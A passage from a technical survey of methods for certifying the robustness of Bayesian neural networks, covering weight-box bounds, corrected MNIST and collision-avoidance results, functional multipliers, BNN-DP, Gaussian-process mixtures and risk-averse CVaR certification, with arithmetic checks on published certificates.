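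These numbers came from the faulty code that Batten and colleagues identified, which merges the safe boxes one weight at a time and so counts networks that lie in none of them. Suppose a network has as many weights as the VCAS network, and the algorithm draws 10,000 boxes with a margin of 1, all of which pass the check. Each box has a mass of at most 0.683^7177 ≈ 10^−1190, so together they prove a bound below 10^−1185. For each weight, however, the 10,000 intervals merge into one range that extends nearly five standard deviations on each side of the mean, so the faulty code would report about 0.98. With enough boxes, it returns a value close to 1, however little mass the boxes hold.

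Batten and colleagues corrected the code and re-ran it on the six MNIST networks from 2020. The average bound was 72% for the network with two layers of 256 neurons, 22% for two layers of 512, and zero for two layers of 1,024, the only one of the six with more than a million weights. They published no corrected figures for VCAS, so the VCAS bounds should not count as certificates until someone repeats the experiment.

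### Nearly deterministic benchmarks

The six MNIST networks are also unusual BNNs. Their posterior standard deviations are only about 0.00001, so certifying them is almost the same problem as certifying an ordinary network. A margin of 5 standard deviations lets each weight move by 0.00005, which changes the input to a first-layer neuron by at most 0.04, even if all 784 pixels are white. A change of 0.025 in every pixel changes that neuron's input by up to 1 if its weights are about 0.05 in size.

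The values of P_safe confirm this. For the network with one layer of 256 neurons, the bound on P_safe was above 99.9% or below 0.1% for 89.1% of the correctly classified images. Nearly all the networks in the posterior behave alike, so the average bound is close to the share of images that the method can certify. Several of the averages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 50, such as 26% (13 images) and 72% (36 images).

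To test the method on a more typical posterior, Batten and colleagues trained two smaller networks with standard deviations of about 0.001. With the same margin of 5, the weights of a first-layer neuron could change its input by up to 3.9, so weight uncertainty matters much more. These networks also resisted attacks better. Under a projected gradient descent attack with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, a network with two layers of 50 neurons kept 70% accuracy, compared with at most 42% for the six older networks. The networks also differ in size and training, so the wider posterior may not be the only reason.

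### Growing each box until the check fails

A fixed margin has to work for every input. An input far from the decision boundary allows a large box, but one near the boundary needs a small box, which holds almost no probability mass in a large network. Batten and colleagues therefore let the box size depend on the input. Their first algorithm, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), works as follows.

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
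2. Build a small box around it, in which every weight ranges over λ standard deviations on each side.
3. Check the box with linear bound propagation. If it passes, try a box two steps wide, then three, and so on.
4. When a box fails, keep the last one that passed and draw the next weight vector.

In the two-weight network from the explanation of the box algorithm, both weights have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the output must be at least 0.5 for inputs in [0.9, 1.1]. PIE starts at the mean and widens the margin by half a standard deviation at a time. It accepts the first five boxes and rejects the sixth, in which the output can fall to 0.441. Without anyone having to guess the margin, PIE therefore arrives at 2.5 standard deviations, which gives a box with a probability mass of 0.975.

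The second algorithm, Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE), grows the box unevenly. It computes the gradient of the output's safety with respect to each weight at the drawn weight vector. If raising a weight makes the output safer, its upper limit moves 1 + ρ times as fast as its lower limit. If lowering it does, the lower limit moves faster by the same factor. If the gradient is zero, as it is for weights that feed an inactive ReLU neuron, both limits move at the faster rate.

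In the two-weight network, raising either weight raises the output. With ρ = 1, the upper limits move outward twice as fast as the lower ones, and after five steps both weights range over [0.75, 1.5]. The lowest output over this box is still 0.506, but the box's probability mass rises from 0.975 to 0.988.

The gradient describes the network only near the draw, so a large ρ can push the box into unsafe weights. From the same draws and starting size, PIE never gives a lower bound than fixed boxes do, because its first box is the fixed box. Batten and colleagues state that the same holds for GIE, but it can fail because GIE's first box is already larger. Suppose that a network computes 1 − ReLU(w), that outputs of at least 0.9 are safe, and that the draw is w = −1 with a standard deviation of 1. The fixed box with a margin of 1 is [−2, 0], where the output is always 1. The gradient at −1 is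 zero, so with ρ = 0.5 GIE starts from [−2.5, 0.5]. The output at w = 0.5 is 0.5, so GIE rejects this box and keeps nothing. A small starting box makes this unlikely in practice.

All three methods used the same number of bound-propagation calls per image, and the fixed boxes had the added advantage of a margin tuned by grid search. The table shows the average lower bound on P_safe in percent. In the network names, 2x256 means two hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

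| Network | Accuracy (%) | Permitted change | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1x128 | 96 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST 1x256 | 94 | 0.025 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| MNIST 1x512 | 94 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST 2x256 | 92 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| MNIST 2x512 | 82 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST 2x1024 | 68 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST 2x50, wider posterior | 96 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
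| MNIST 2x150, wider posterior | 92 | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 72 | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

Most of the improvement on the one-layer networks comes from growing the boxes, and the gradients add only one or two points. The gradients matter more for the 2x50 network and for CIFAR-10. For one CIFAR-10 image, setting ρ to 0.2 raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time.

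The abstract's claim that the new bounds are up to 40% tighter does not match the table. The largest gain in an average bound is 32 percentage points, for 1x128, and the new bound for 1x512 is 3.7 times the old one.

The bounds in the CIFAR-10 row apply only to the unaltered image, because the permitted change is zero. They measure how much of the posterior provably classifies that image correctly, and give no guarantee against an attacker. Only the network's last three layers are Bayesian, and its five convolutional layers have fixed weights.

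PIE took at least eight steps to reach a meaningful bound on the MNIST networks and at most 13 to reach its maximum. This fits the abrupt rise in mass between margins of 4 and 5 in networks of about 100,000 weights. A larger step size would need fewer steps but would overshoot the largest safe box by more.

Neither algorithm removes the difficulty with larger networks. Batten and colleagues note that as networks grow, the bound depends more on a single large box, while bound propagation becomes looser and rejects large boxes more often. They expect tighter verifiers to help with both.

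### The study of 1.8 million collision-avoidance cells

The largest reported use of weight boxes is the horizontal collision-avoidance system (HCAS) in the 2023 preprint by Wicker and colleagues. The system consists of 40 BNNs, each trained on its own part of the data, that advise a pilot to hold course or turn weakly or strongly left or right. Computing both bounds on P_safe for all 1.8 million cells of the input space took 61 hours with parallel computation. Overall, 74% of cells were reported as safe, but this is an average over advisories with quite different results.

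| Correct advisory | Cells | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₀ | 795,853 | 77.9% | 21.1% | 0.9% |
| φ₁ | 324,443 | 79.3% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| φ₂ | 323,175 | 79.7% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| φ₃, strong left | 178,853 | 53.4% | 34.0% | 12.5% |
| φ₄, strong right | 189,991 | 55.0% | 37.0% | 7.9% |

Wicker and colleagues conjecture that the strong turns do worst because the dataset contains fewer examples of them. They suggest collecting more data for these advisories or training the networks for robustness.

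The stated settings cannot produce this certificate, which would be the most complete for any BNN. Each network has four inputs, 125 hidden neurons and five outputs, so it has 4 × 125 + 125 + 125 × 5 + 5 = 1,255 weights and biases. According to the preprint, all the HCAS experiments use five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. The mass of such a box is at most 0.9876^1255 ≈ 1.5 × 10^−7, so five of them hold less than one millionth of the posterior. Certifying a cell as safe requires safe boxes with a total mass above 0.98, and certifying it as unsafe requires unsafe boxes with a mass above 0.95, so every cell should be undecided. Elsewhere, the preprint describes the networks as having about 5,000 parameters, which would make the mass even smaller.

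Several possible explanations do not work:

- **The 2020 coding error.** Merging the five intervals for each weight would give a bound of about 0.09, even if all five boxes passed the check.
- **A margin in units of variance.** Scaling the margin by the variance, as the pseudocode does, makes a box smaller unless the standard deviation is above 1, and the prior variance was only 0.5.
- **An absolute margin of 2.5.** This could give the boxes enough mass. But unless some of the weights or biases in the last layer are larger than 2.5, each box would also contain networks that ignore their input and prefer any given advisory, so no box could pass either check.
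- **An HMC posterior.** Five stored networks can hold all the mass of a five-network list. However, the preprint derives the running time of the study from the time per cell for variational inference.

The experiments may have used different settings from the stated ones, but the preprint does not resolve the conflict. In 2024 the same group reported lower bounds for an HCAS network of the same size, averaged over 1,000 test inputs, and showed that the bounds rise with the margin and the number of boxes. The main text of the 2024 work does not mention the 1.8 million cells or the 2020 error. The percentages may still be correct, but a reader cannot treat them as certified without a new run whose boxes can be inspected.

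The counts also have smaller problems. For strong left turns, the safe, unsafe and undecided cells add up to 189,763, almost 11,000 more than the stated total. Two other rows are off by a few dozen cells.

The same arithmetic affects other results in the preprint. The regression on concrete strength used ten boxes with a margin of 2 on a network with about 1,000 weights. The boxes' total mass is at most 6 × 10^−20, yet the reported radii depend on proving that P_safe is above 0.7. The problem also affects the MNIST bounds on both P_safe and the averaged prediction, for which the preprint gives five boxes with a margin of 2.5 on a network with about 100,000 weights.

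### Checks on a reported bound

Anyone who reviews a certificate can start with this calculation, which takes a minute. For independent Gaussian weights and N boxes with margin γ, the lower bound on P_safe cannot exceed

N × erf(γ/√2)ⁿ

where n counts the uncertain weights and biases, with each shared convolutional weight counted once. If a paper reports a higher value, then either the settings or the code must differ from the description. The test needs n, N, γ and the unit of γ, so a good report states all four. If the algorithm grows its boxes, it should report the mass of each box instead.

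If the boxes themselves are available, a reviewer can test their claimed mass more directly by drawing 100 networks from the posterior and checking whether their weights fall inside a box. This requires no verifier. If the mass is 0.98, about 98% of the draws should fall inside, and the chance that ten draws would all miss is 0.02^10, or about 10^−17. This test would have exposed the 2020 error at once. A reviewer can also attack networks inside the boxes, especially at the corners where the lowest outputs are likely to occur. One successful attack proves that a box is unsafe, even if bound propagation certified it.

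Comparing the bound with sampled networks is more common, but it is weaker evidence. A lower bound is wrong if it exceeds the share of sampled networks that survive an attack by more than sampling error can explain, but a bound that passes this test can also be wrong. Suppose that P_safe is really 0.97, the boxes hold a mass of 10^−7, and faulty code reports 0.95. No attack can expose the error, because the reported value is below the true one, but the code has not proved that value. The 2020 MNIST bounds looked tight because they agreed closely with sampling, even though the code had overestimated them.

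Wicker and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023. They ran 100 attacks of 25 steps each on an MNIST image, and all the results lay between their lower and upper bounds. A sound method must pass this test, but many unsound ones would too.

Sampling is a better guide to how loose the bounds are. Batten and colleagues drew 50 networks from each posterior and counted how many IBP could verify. For most of the BNNs, this share was clearly higher than any of the box bounds, so much of the gap comes from the boxes rather than from vulnerable networks. IBP also fails to verify some robust networks, so the bounds are at least this loose, apart from sampling error. That error is considerable for a single image, where an estimate from 50 draws is accurate only to within 0.23 at 99% confidence.

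### Rounding errors

The proofs behind these bounds assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Graphics processors usually work in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. At a margin of 5.6, the probability that a weight stays within its range is 1 − 2.1 × 10^−8, which rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. A program that multiplies a million such factors therefore returns a mass of 1, although the true value is 0.979. For ten million weights, it still returns 1, although the true value is 0.81.

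Large networks need margins of this size, so the error occurs where precision matters most. The fix is to use the probability of leaving the range, which a computer can represent accurately, and to sum the logarithms in double precision. For a lower bound, every step should round down.

Bound propagation has the same weakness. In single precision, the rounding error in a sum of 784 products can reach about 5 × 10^−5 times the sum of their absolute values. If the absolute values add up to 40, the error can reach 0.002, so a box that passes the check by 0.001 may contain an unsafe network. Sound implementations round lower limits down and upper limits up at every step. A simpler precaution is to require each box to pass by more than the largest possible rounding error.

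Even then, the certificate covers a network computed in exact arithmetic. The deployed network also rounds, and its rounding may differ between hardware. A reviewer should therefore ask how much its scores can differ from the exact ones, and whether the check allows for that difference.

### Which posterior the bound is about

A bound on P_safe applies to the approximate posterior, which may be far from the exact one, as the narrow MNIST posteriors probably are. If their prior was a standard normal distribution, as it was for Batten and colleagues' own networks, a standard deviation of 0.00001 adds at least 11 to the KL penalty for each weight. That is at least 1.1 million for the 101,770 weights of the 1x128 network.

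A network that gave every digit a probability of 0.1 on 60,000 training images would lose only about 138,000 in log-likelihood. Ordinary variational inference weighs the log-likelihood and the KL term equally, so its objective would be better for a much wider posterior, even one that had learned almost nothing. This suggests that training either gave the KL term a much smaller weight or stopped long before the standard deviations had settled.

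A narrow posterior makes certification easier, because every margin is small in absolute terms. A team could raise its bounds by shrinking the standard deviations, without making any network more robust. A reviewer should ask for the typical standard deviation of the weights alongside the bound, and for evidence that the BNN is still uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. Otherwise, a high P_safe may come from a posterior that is effectively a single network.

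### Whether branch and bound could help

A single unsafe corner makes a fixed or grown box fail, whereas branch and bound would split the box and check the parts separately. In the two-weight example, the box with a margin of 3 has a mass of 0.9946 but fails, because the output is 0.441 when both weights are 0.7.

1. Cut the range of each weight in half at 1. Three of the four parts pass, and the one in which both weights are below 1 fails.
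2. Cut the failed part in the same way, at 0.85. Again three parts pass, and only the corner where both weights lie between 0.7 and 0.85 fails.
3. That corner has a mass of 0.0043, so the six parts that passed prove a bound of 0.990.

This is better than the 0.975 from PIE and the 0.988 from GIE. The parts cannot overlap either, so their masses simply add up.

Splitting a weight box into smaller parts is difficult because there are so many weights. Halving the ranges of 20 weights creates about a million parts, and the other 99,980 weights of a typical MNIST network keep their full ranges. Splitting can work if a few weights cause most of the looseness, but in a fully connected layer the looseness usually comes from many small contributions. For networks as small as those in HCAS, splitting the inputs looks more promising. Halving the range of each of the four inputs gives 16 parts, and a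 weight box counts as safe if it passes the check on all of them. This tightens the bounds without losing any posterior mass, but it cannot remove the looseness that comes from the weights.

In 2025, Boetius and colleagues presented a branch-and-bound method for a related problem, networks with fixed weights and random inputs. One could treat a BNN's weights as additional random inputs, but the method's verifier would then have to handle products of two unknowns, and the number of random quantities would rise from a few to thousands.

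Branch and bound already works for posteriors that consist of stored samples, because each sampled network has fixed weights and a complete verifier can split its inputs or ReLU neurons.

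## Bounding the averaged prediction

Certifying a BNN that averages its networks' outputs to make a prediction requires bounding the average at every input in T. Weight boxes can provide this bound, but they have the same problem on large networks as they do with P_safe. The more successful methods bound the values passed between layers, which are far fewer than the weights.

### Weight boxes for the average

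For P_safe, a weight box counts only if every network in it satisfies the specification. For the average, every box counts. Wicker and colleagues take boxes J₁, J₂, … that do not overlap and use bound propagation to limit the output over each one. Let P(Jᵢ) be the mass of a box and aᵢ the lowest probability that any network in it gives class c at any input in T. Then, at every input in T, the averaged probability of class c is at least

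Σ P(Jᵢ) aᵢ + 0 × (1 − Σ P(Jᵢ))

The second term accounts for the networks outside all the boxes. The method does not analyze their outputs, so the lower bound uses 0, the smallest possible probability, for each of them. The upper bound uses the highest probability in each box and 1 for each network outside the boxes.

Suppose that every network in the boxes gives the correct class a probability between 0.80 and 0.95 throughout T.

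| Mass in the boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.784 | 0.951 |
| 0.9 | 0.720 | 0.955 |
| 0.6 | 0.480 | 0.970 |
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.995 |

If the boxes have a mass of 0.6, the lower bound no longer proves that the averaged prediction is correct, even though every network in them assigns the correct class a probability of at least 0.8.

The gap between the two bounds is at least the posterior mass outside the boxes, so a gap of 0.08 implies that the boxes hold at least 92% of the posterior. In the 2023 preprint's collision-avoidance experiments, the reported gaps for variational inference averaged 0.08 and reached about 0.16. But the stated boxes hold less than a millionth of the posterior, so every gap should have been almost exactly 1. The HMC gaps averaged 0.11 and reached 0.72, which is possible because each HMC box is a single stored network with a definite probability.

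The preprint estimates that the number of boxes must grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons. But at a fixed margin, each box's mass shrinks exponentially with the number of weights, so the number of boxes must grow exponentially too.

### Regression, where outputs have no limits

The preprint extends the bound to regression by replacing the softmax with the identity function. A network's raw output is unbounded, so the worst value for networks outside the boxes is minus infinity. This makes the lower bound minus infinity unless the boxes cover the whole posterior, which a finite number of bounded boxes cannot do for a Gaussian. The preprint's regression experiments avoid the problem because they report P_safe instead of the averaged output.

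One way to repair the bound is to use HMC, where the boxes are the stored networks, so a certificate that includes all of them leaves no mass uncovered. Another is to limit each network's output before averaging. If a controller limits every steering angle to 30 degrees either way, an uncovered mass of 1% contributes only −0.3 degrees to the lower bound.

A third repair keeps the Gaussian posterior and the raw outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncovered networks contribute at most

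√(E[f(x)²] × uncovered mass)

to the average in either direction, and the layers' means and variances give a limit on E[f(x)²]. Take the two-weight example again, with means of 1, standard deviations of 0.1 and T = [0.9, 1.1]. E[f(x)²] is at most 1.01 × 1.01 × 1.21 = 1.23. A box around the mean with a margin of 3 has a mass of 0.9946 and a lowest output of 0.441, so it contributes at least 0.439. The uncovered networks can subtract at most √(1.23 × 0.0054) ≈ 0.08, which leaves a lower bound of about 0.36. The same steps give an upper bound of about 1.93.

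The true average ranges only from 0.9 to 1.1. Most of the bound's looseness comes from treating every network in the box as if it were as bad as the worst one. Smaller boxes would reduce this error, but a large network would need far too many of them.

### The reported image certificates

Wicker and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on 1,000 MNIST test images. The average lower bound on the probability of the correct class stayed above 0.5 for changes of up to 0.075 per pixel. They also certified the network's uncertainty on pictures of clothing, where it never gave any digit a confidence above about 0.25 before an attack. Each image took about 25 seconds on one processor core.

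The traffic-sign network has two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and 471,000 parameters. With changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, the correct class was certified for a reported 53.8% of 250 test images, although that would be 134.5 images. For one speed-limit sign, the lower bound on the averaged probability was 0.81. The network was trained in a special way that makes certification easier, and its test accuracy was 72%. Ordinary training raised the accuracy to 98%, but certification then failed on every image tried.

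The stated boxes cannot produce these bounds. The MNIST boxes hold almost none of the posterior, and the three traffic-sign boxes with a margin of 3 together hold less than 10^−551 of it, so the formula gives a lower bound of practically 0 and an upper bound of practically 1. For a lower bound of 0.81, the boxes must hold at least 81% of the posterior. With 471,000 weights, even a single box at the best centre would need a margin of about 5.05 to hold that much. To certify uncertainty by proving that no traffic-sign class exceeds an averaged probability of 0.55, the boxes must hold more than 45% of the posterior.

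The software may have averaged the boxes' output limits with equal weights and left out the uncovered networks, which would explain the size of the reported numbers. Those numbers would then be valid for a device that averages one network from each box, but not for the whole posterior. Until someone recomputes them, the traffic-sign and clothing results do not certify the BNN's averaged prediction.

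In their 2024 conference paper, Wicker and colleagues extended the experiments to medical images and driving, with networks of up to four hidden layers and more than 16,000 inputs. Some of the posteriors were provably uncertain on random noise but not on more structured unfamiliar inputs. Random noise is therefore a weak test. Even if the bounds were correct, the preprint's 398 successes out of 400 on noise images would not predict how a network treats an unfamiliar road sign.

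### Multipliers between the layers

In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) bound the average without using boxes of weights. They divide the network into layers and link them with functions called functional multipliers.

Let x₀ be the input, x₁ to x_K the values after each layer, and c(x_K) the quantity to bound. For a classifier, c is the probability of a rival class minus that of the correct class, and the averaged decision is robust if the average of c is negative throughout T for every rival. Choose any function λₖ for each layer. The identity

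c(x_K) = [c(x_K) − λ_K(x_K)] + Σ [λₖ₊₁(xₖ₊₁) − λₖ(xₖ)] + λ₁(x₁)

always holds, where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1, because the multipliers cancel. Now average over the weights. Since the weights of different layers are independent, each term in the sum becomes a function of xₖ alone, and its average cannot exceed its maximum over all possible values of xₖ. Adding up the maxima gives an upper bound on the average of c. A gradient method then adjusts the multipliers to make this bound as low as possible.

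A small example shows what a multiplier contributes. Let X be a normal variable with centre 1 and standard deviation 1, cut off outside [0, 1], and suppose the aim is an upper bound on the average of exp(−X). The largest value of exp(−X) on the interval is 1, which is a valid but crude bound. The linear multiplier λ(x) = θx also uses the mean of X, which is 0.54, and gives

max over x of [exp(−x) − θx] + 0.54θ

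At the best choice, θ = −0.63, the bound is 0.66, and the true average is 0.61. Berrada and colleagues work through the same example but take the mean to be 1, although the cut-off lowers it to 0.54. Their result of 0.37 is below the true average, so it is not an upper bound. The mistake does not affect their BNNs, because they cut off each weight's distribution symmetrically, which leaves its mean unchanged.

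The best multipliers make the bound exact. The last is λ_K = c, and each earlier λₖ is the average of λₖ₊₁ after one more layer. Computing them exactly is intractable, so Berrada and colleagues restrict the multipliers to simple families. Linear multipliers give closed-form solutions for the hidden layers. The last term, which contains the softmax, takes up to 3^d small computations for d classes, or 59,049 for ten classes. For a fixed network with random noise on its inputs, Berrada and colleagues add an exponential term to the first multiplier, which captures more about the noise distribution than its mean.

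The maxima exist only if the values in every layer are bounded. A Gaussian posterior violates this condition, so they cut each weight's distribution at three standard deviations. They reused the six MNIST networks from the 2020 work on weight boxes and counted how many of 500 test images they could certify:

| Network | Permitted change | Linear bound propagation | Functional multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
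| 1x128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 1x256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% |
| 1x512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| 2x256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% |
| 2x512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% |
| 2x1024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% |

Linear bound propagation took about 17 seconds, and the multipliers added almost nine minutes. These posteriors are narrow enough to make the networks nearly deterministic, so the table provides little evidence about BNNs with substantial weight uncertainty.

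The certificates cover only the clipped posterior. For the 1x128 network, the clipped region contains about 10^−119 of the original posterior's probability. But a network drawn from the original posterior has on average only about 275 of its 101,770 weights outside the limits, most of them by a small amount, so the averaged predictions should be almost the same, though there is no proof of this. A manufacturer who wants the certificates to apply can deploy the clipped posterior instead, by redrawing any weight that falls outside its limits.

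Dropout networks need no clipping, because each weight is either on or off. Berrada and colleagues tested some of them as detectors that reject an image if no class receives high confidence. Such detectors are usually scored by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a familiar image receives more confidence than a foreign one. For a dropout network with 11.8 million neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against images from CIFAR-100, they raised the guaranteed AUC from 0% to 29.5% for changes of up to 0.001 per pixel. Guessing scores 50%, so this guarantee does not show that the detector beats guessing. An attack left the AUC at 67.4%, so the true worst case lies between 29.5% and 67.4%. Their BNN for digits had a guaranteed AUC of 65.0% against handwritten letters for changes of up to 0.01.

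### Averaging one layer at a time

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, start from the same exact solution and approximate it differently. They treat the network as a random process in which each layer is one time step, and they compute the average backwards, as dynamic programming does. Let V_K(z) be the averaged output when the last hidden layer has the values z. For each earlier layer,

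Vₖ₋₁(z) = average over the weights of that layer of Vₖ(next layer's values)

At the input, V₀(x) is the averaged prediction of the whole network. The value functions Vₖ are the best multipliers in the method of Berrada and colleagues. BNN-DP bounds each Vₖ between two simple functions and uses these bounds to derive bounds on Vₖ₋₁.

Suppose a network has one hidden neuron and outputs w₂ReLU(w₁x + b). The weight w₁ has mean 1, the bias b has mean −1, and both have standard deviation 0.5. The weight w₂ has mean 2, and T is [0.9, 1.1].

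1. Start at the output. If the hidden value is z, the average of w₂z is 2z. The spread of w₂ has no effect.
2. Move back one layer. For a given x, the neuron's input w₁x + b is Gaussian, with mean x − 1 and variance 0.25x² + 0.25.
3. The average of a ReLU over a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s has the closed form mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s), where φ is the standard normal density. At x = 0.9, 1 and 1.1 it is 0.221, 0.282 and 0.349.
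4. This average is a convex function of x, so the tangent at x = 1 lies below it and the straight line between its two ends lies above it. It is therefore between 0.218 and 0.349 on T.
5. Multiply by 2. The averaged output is between 0.436 and 0.698, and its true range is 0.443 to 0.698.

Interval arithmetic with weights cut off at three standard deviations would place the neuron's output between 0 and 3.25. BNN-DP avoids this because it never searches for the worst weights, and its advantage grows with the number of inputs. For a neuron that sums 784 inputs, step 2 uses the standard deviation of the sum, whereas a weight box with a margin of 5 standard deviations allows the sum to move 140 times as much. In the two-weight network of the regression example, BNN-DP gives the true range, 0.9 to 1.1.

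With more hidden layers, the value functions are curved, and a straight line cannot follow them closely over the unlimited range of a Gaussian. BNN-DP therefore divides the possible values of each layer into regions, usually a box that holds nearly all the probability and everything outside it. Straight lines bound the value function in the box, and a separate formula handles the outside, where the Gaussian density falls faster than any line grows. For classification, the method also divides the output scores into regions and multiplies the worst softmax value in each by the region's probability.

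This step resembles the weight-box bound but works in a much smaller space. If the previous layer's values are fixed, ten independent output scores all fall, with probability 0.9, in a box that extends about 2.6 standard deviations either side of their means. For the same probability, the margin rises to 3.7 for a hidden layer of 512 neurons and 4.9 for 100,000 weights. Splitting the box into more parts tightens the bounds, but the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

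The printed bound for a ReLU's upper tail holds only if the tail starts above the neuron's mean. With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 1 and a tail that starts at 0, the formula gives an upper bound of 5.4 on a quantity that equals 10, so software that applies it in such cases can produce an invalid certificate. The printed formulas for the main box swap a minimum and a maximum. This can make the box too small or empty, but the bounds remain sound as long as the program computes the probability of its regions correctly.

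BNN-DP assumes Gaussian weights that are independent between neurons, although weights feeding the same neuron may be correlated. It averages over networks separately at each input, so it cannot bound P_safe, which depends on whether the same network is safe at every input.

### How well BNN-DP works

Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with the functional multipliers, not with weight boxes. They argue that boxes work only for small networks or narrow posteriors, which is consistent with the mass arithmetic. They measured the width of the certified interval for the averaged output on two regression tasks, a noisy sine function of two inputs and the movements of a robot arm (Kin8nm). The multipliers in this table use weights truncated at five standard deviations.

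| Network | Input change | Sine: BNN-DP | Sine: multipliers | Robot arm: BNN-DP | Robot arm: multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x512 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 6.4 | 0.041 | 12.6 |
| 2x256 | 0.001 | 0.376 | 599 | 0.968 | 9,421 |
| 3x256 | 0.0005 | 14.2 | 275,408 | 69.5 | 3,441,471 |

Both methods averaged about ten seconds or less on the sine task. BNN-DP's intervals are up to four orders of magnitude tighter, as the paper's abstract claims. With three layers of 256 neurons, however, even its intervals are useless, because their width of 14 is many times the range of a sine function. The permitted input change in that row is also tiny.

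On MNIST, the largest change per pixel that BNN-DP certified averaged 0.0131 for one layer of 512 neurons, 0.0049 for two layers of 256 and 0.0032 for three layers of 64. The multiplier method reached 0.0073 and 0.0023 on the first two networks, with weights truncated at three standard deviations, and took far longer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 grey levels, the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so a certificate for a smaller change covers no image except the original.

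For the convolutional networks, all the radii were far below this limit. On CIFAR-10 with three convolutional layers, BNN-DP certified a radius of 0.00011 in about 2 seconds, and the multiplier method certified 0.00021 in about 200 seconds. Adams and colleagues attribute the multiplier method's larger radius to the part of the posterior that clipping removes. For a BNN with two layers of 48 neurons, they calculate that clipping at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior.

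All these methods bound the exact average over the posterior, but a device can average only a finite number of networks. If it draws 100 networks for each query, a class probability can differ from the exact average by up to 0.16 at 99% confidence, so a certified average of 0.60 may not guarantee the correct class. The stopping rule of Denoodt and Hess can close this gap. If a certificate proves that the exact average favours the correct class throughout T, the rule returns that class at the chosen confidence for any input in T that an attacker picks before the draws. A manufacturer can instead store a fixed list of networks, whose average is one large network with fixed weights that ordinary verifiers can check.

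### Replacing the network with Gaussian processes

*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) approximates the whole distribution of the outputs instead of only its average. The method has a proven error bound and works for trained networks of finite width, whereas the classical link to GPs is for infinitely wide networks.

1. At a fixed set of inputs, the first layer's outputs are Gaussian because its weights are.
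2. Replace this Gaussian with a finite list of points, each with a probability.
3. Push the points through the activation function, which is easy because there are finitely many.
4. Multiply by the next layer's Gaussian weights. Each point produces one Gaussian, so the result is a mixture of Gaussians.
5. Merge similar components to keep the mixture small, and repeat for the next layer.

The method measures the error of each step with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, replacing a standard normal distribution with two equally likely points at −0.80 and 0.80 gives an error of 0.60, and using more points reduces the error. Adams and colleagues combine the errors of all the steps into one bound and prove that, for any finite set of inputs, this bound can be made as small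 as desired. In their experiments, small mixtures were usually accurate, but the computation grew with depth.

The Wasserstein bound limits how far averaged predictions can differ. The means of two distributions differ by at most their Wasserstein distance. A softmax probability changes by at most 0.36 times the distance between two score vectors, so the averaged probabilities differ by at most 0.36 times the Wasserstein distance. If the mixture gives a class an averaged probability of 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.2, the BNN gives that class at least 0.54.

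This would be enough to certify a decision when T consists of, say, 20 rotated copies of one image, but not when T contains all images within 2/255 of the original, because the guarantee covers only the chosen points. A certificate for such a region would need bounds on both the error and the mixture's own average that hold throughout T. Adams and colleagues use the mixtures to measure uncertainty on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to choose priors for BNNs, not to certify robustness.

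### The average of the worst outcomes

An average can be satisfactory even if a large minority of networks fail badly. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore bounds the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the output. At risk level α, this is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Let h be the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class, so that a positive h means a mistake. Suppose ten outcomes are equally likely, eight with h = −0.9 and the other two with h = 0.3 and h = 0.7. The ordinary average is −0.62, which looks safe, but the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.5.

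The RAC-BNN method draws inputs from T and weight vectors from the posterior and computes the outputs. It summarises the outputs in two ways. The first is a template polytope, a shape whose sides face directions the user fixes in advance. The method places each side at the farthest sampled output in its direction. With two output values, 16 sides and 665 independent samples, a new output falls outside the shape with probability at most 5%, at 95% confidence. If the software pairs every sampled input with every sampled weight vector, the outputs are not independent and this guarantee does not apply as stated.

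The second summary is an interval for the CVaR, and the user also chooses its width. For an error of 0.1 on MNIST at 95% confidence, RAC-BNN uses 2,520 samples at risk level α = 1 and 38,844 at α = 0.25. Halving the error or the risk level roughly quadruples the number of samples. At α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary average, and Hoeffding's inequality needs only 738 samples for the same error and confidence, since h lies between −1 and 1.

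A BNN for images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) shows why the risk level matters. With pixel noise of up to 0.1, the average of h was −0.19, but it was 0.44 over the worst half of the outcomes and 0.89 over the worst quarter, each with an error of at most 0.1. For the MNIST network, the value stayed near −1 at every risk level.

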